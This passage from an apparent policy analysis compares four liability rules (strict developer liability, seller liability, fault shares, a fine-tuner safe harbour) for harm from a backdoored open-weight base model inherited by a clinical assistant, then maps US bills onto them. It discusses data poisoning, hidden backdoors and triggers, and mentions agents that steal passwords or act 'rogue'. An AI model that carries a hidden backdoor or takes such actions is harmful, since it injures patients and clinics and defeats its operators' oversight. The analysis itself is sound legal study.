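Legislators could combine these ideas in many ways, but most proposals come close to one of four rules:

1. The base developer is strictly liable for a defect in its release.
2. The seller of the finished product is fully liable and can recover from the base developer.
3. Each party pays for its own share of the fault.
4. A fine-tuner that runs specified tests and keeps specified records is not liable.

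The table shows the result of applying each rule alone to the $10 million injury, with the same shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The figures for the third rule use several liability, and those for the fourth assume that B qualifies for protection and nobody takes over its share.

| Rule | Patient recovers if A and B can pay | If A is unreachable | If A is unreachable and B has only $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
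| Strict liability on A | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full responsibility on B | $10 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| Fault-based shares | $10 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Safe harbour for B | $7 million | $1 million | $1 million |

For poisoned data, strict liability on the base developer fits the least-cost argument best. It also means patients don't have to argue over how carefully A filtered its sources. Its weakness is that it relies on A, so the patient gets nothing when A is out of reach, as the second column of figures shows.

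It would also discourage open release more than the other three. In the earlier example, one backdoored product used by 500 clinics causes $3.65 million of harm a year. If 1,000 such products inherit the fault at the same strength, A faces $3.65 billion in liability in a single year for a model it released for free. Even if only one base model in 1,000 has such a backdoor, the average liability per base model is $3.65 million a year. A company might respond by charging for the model or keeping the weights on its own servers. A university would probably stop publishing weights. Some of that caution would be healthy, but it would also leave outsiders with fewer models to inspect, and the methods described earlier for finding and removing backdoors all need access to the weights. A cap on damages or an exemption for non-commercial releases would reduce this effect but leave more of the loss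 with patients or fine-tuners.

Making the seller fully responsible compensates the patient best, provided B has enough money. When B has only $3 million, the patient receives less than under fault-based shares, because C no longer contributes. A legislature that chose this rule would have good reason to require sellers to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers.

This rule leaves developers freer to publish weights but changes which weights people use. Suppose A's free model has a one in 1,000 chance of a backdoor and a competitor's screened model has a one in 10,000 chance. B's expected liability is $3,650 a year with A's model and $365 with the other, so B should be willing to pay up to $3,285 a year more for the screened one. Nobody knows the real probabilities yet, and small fine-tuners may buy from whichever large company offers an indemnity. The rule's weak point is B's recourse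 against A. If their only agreement is an "as is" licence, B may be unable to enforce its right to recover, and A will bear little of the loss it could have prevented.

Fault-based shares seem the fairest, since nobody pays for anyone else's carelessness. They would also let a university publish its weights without much fear if it had taken sensible precautions. But the patient has to prove fault against several companies that hold all the records, and the percentages are hard to predict. Hacker and Holweg describe a model's output as depending on both the base developer's work and the customer's, with the customer's influence growing the more it changes the model. The extent of the changes is a poor guide to fault for a backdoor, because B may have changed a great deal without touching the part that did the harm. And if a stranger poisoned A's data so skilfully that no reasonable search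 would have found it, and B and C were careful too, nobody is at fault and the patient recovers nothing.

A safe harbour gives fine-tuners a reason to take inexpensive precautions consistently. B would compare fingerprints, test every published trigger, scan the weights, keep each version of the assistant and log its answers. Together these steps might cost a few thousand dollars a year. The records would help the patient's case against A. Free models would remain attractive to small firms, because using one would no longer risk the whole business.

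If A cannot pay, that protection leaves the patient to bear the loss. A fixed list also weakens B's incentive to do more, because once B has completed it, B gains nothing by choosing a better supplier or spending $10,000 on retraining, even where that would be worthwhile. Regulators would have to update the list whenever attackers learned to evade the scanner it requires. A narrower version would protect B from punitive damages but not from paying compensation, much as the guaranty clause in drug law protects a good-faith buyer from criminal penalties but not from a patient's lawsuit.

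### Where the current proposals fit

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House was relying on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubted that existing law covered AI agents acting on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected this approach to cause disputes over who pays. The Institute for Law & AI has told Congress that, without legislation, liability law may in some cases penalise the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated.

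The AI LEAD Act applies the first rule by default and the second as a fallback. A developer is strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it took all possible care and never dealt with the victim. A court must dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer is in court and can pay, unless the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the product. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable to the same extent the developer would have been, and can then seek indemnity from the developer.

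This would give the patient in the example somebody to sue, but the bill does not make clear who. It defines a substantial modification as one the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. An open licence authorises changes, so B would rarely count as a modifier of A's model and could leave the case whenever A was available. But B also designed the assistant, which makes it the assistant's developer and strictly liable in its own right. Clinic C is also a deployer, so if A and B were both bankrupt, it could be liable in their place, although it only used the product. When developer and deployer are both at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm it caused, which combines two opposite rules. A court would probably read it as several liability.

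The bill's liability provisions have no exemption for free weights, so they would considerably discourage open release. They also forbid terms in contracts between developers and deployers that unreasonably limit liability, which could give B a real claim against A despite an "as is" licence. A 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn uses many of the same section headings, including the special rule for deployers. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes that draft as a move towards product liability that gives both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

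The SAFE AI Act is also closest to the first rule. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on 19 November that includes civil penalties for violations and leaves room for stronger state laws. Such penalties normally go to the government, not to victims. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

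An agent that steals passwords fits that description well. A wrong dose fits less well, because the model only proposes it and a nurse gives it. The word "unintended" could also exclude a backdoor that the developer planted, since the developer intended what the model did. The patient would then need another law for the worst kind of case. The proposal concerns frontier models, so it might not cover a modest base model with many derivatives.

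Two other proposals concern agents that do harm directly. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Both proposals could matter more to the clinic whose passwords were stolen than to the patient who received the wrong dose.

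A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) applies the first rule in its strictest form. It covers only catastrophic harm from frontier models, so a single patient's overdose would be too small to qualify. The bill treats developing and releasing such a model as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, and a developer could not use the model's unexpected behavior as a defense. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer, so A could not pass the loss back to B.

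The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, comes closest to a safe harbour. According to VentureBeat (2025), it would protect AI developers from liability if they disclose how they trained their models and what the models are meant to do. For an inherited backdoor, that would protect the wrong company. A could honestly document a model whose data a stranger had poisoned and stay protected, while B, which relied on those documents, might still have to pay. A safe harbour for fine-tuners would need its own conditions.

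Williams and colleagues recommend regulation more than liability. They want governments to issue voluntary guidance for base developers and fine-tuners now, and to make base developers account for later modifications once those developers are regulated. Governments would impose duties on fine-tuners only if harm from modified models continued, and only on those that knowingly weakened a regulated model's safeguards or had other reason to think they had made it unacceptably risky. Those fine-tuners would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

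This puts most of the burden on A, as the first rule does, and for similar reasons of cost. But the proposal addresses fine-tuners that make a safe model dangerous, which is the reverse of inheriting a backdoor. B would probably owe nothing under it, because B had no reason to suspect the model. Williams and colleagues also concede that many of the duties they list for base developers are impractical once the weights are open, since A cannot, for instance, monitor B's training or revoke B's access. Their voluntary guidance may be more useful here, because it would include advice that fine-tuners build only on models whose developers supply technical documentation and accept incident reports. Courts could treat such guidance as evidence of reasonable care, which would make it similar to a safe harbour, but without guaranteed protection.

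None of the federal proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
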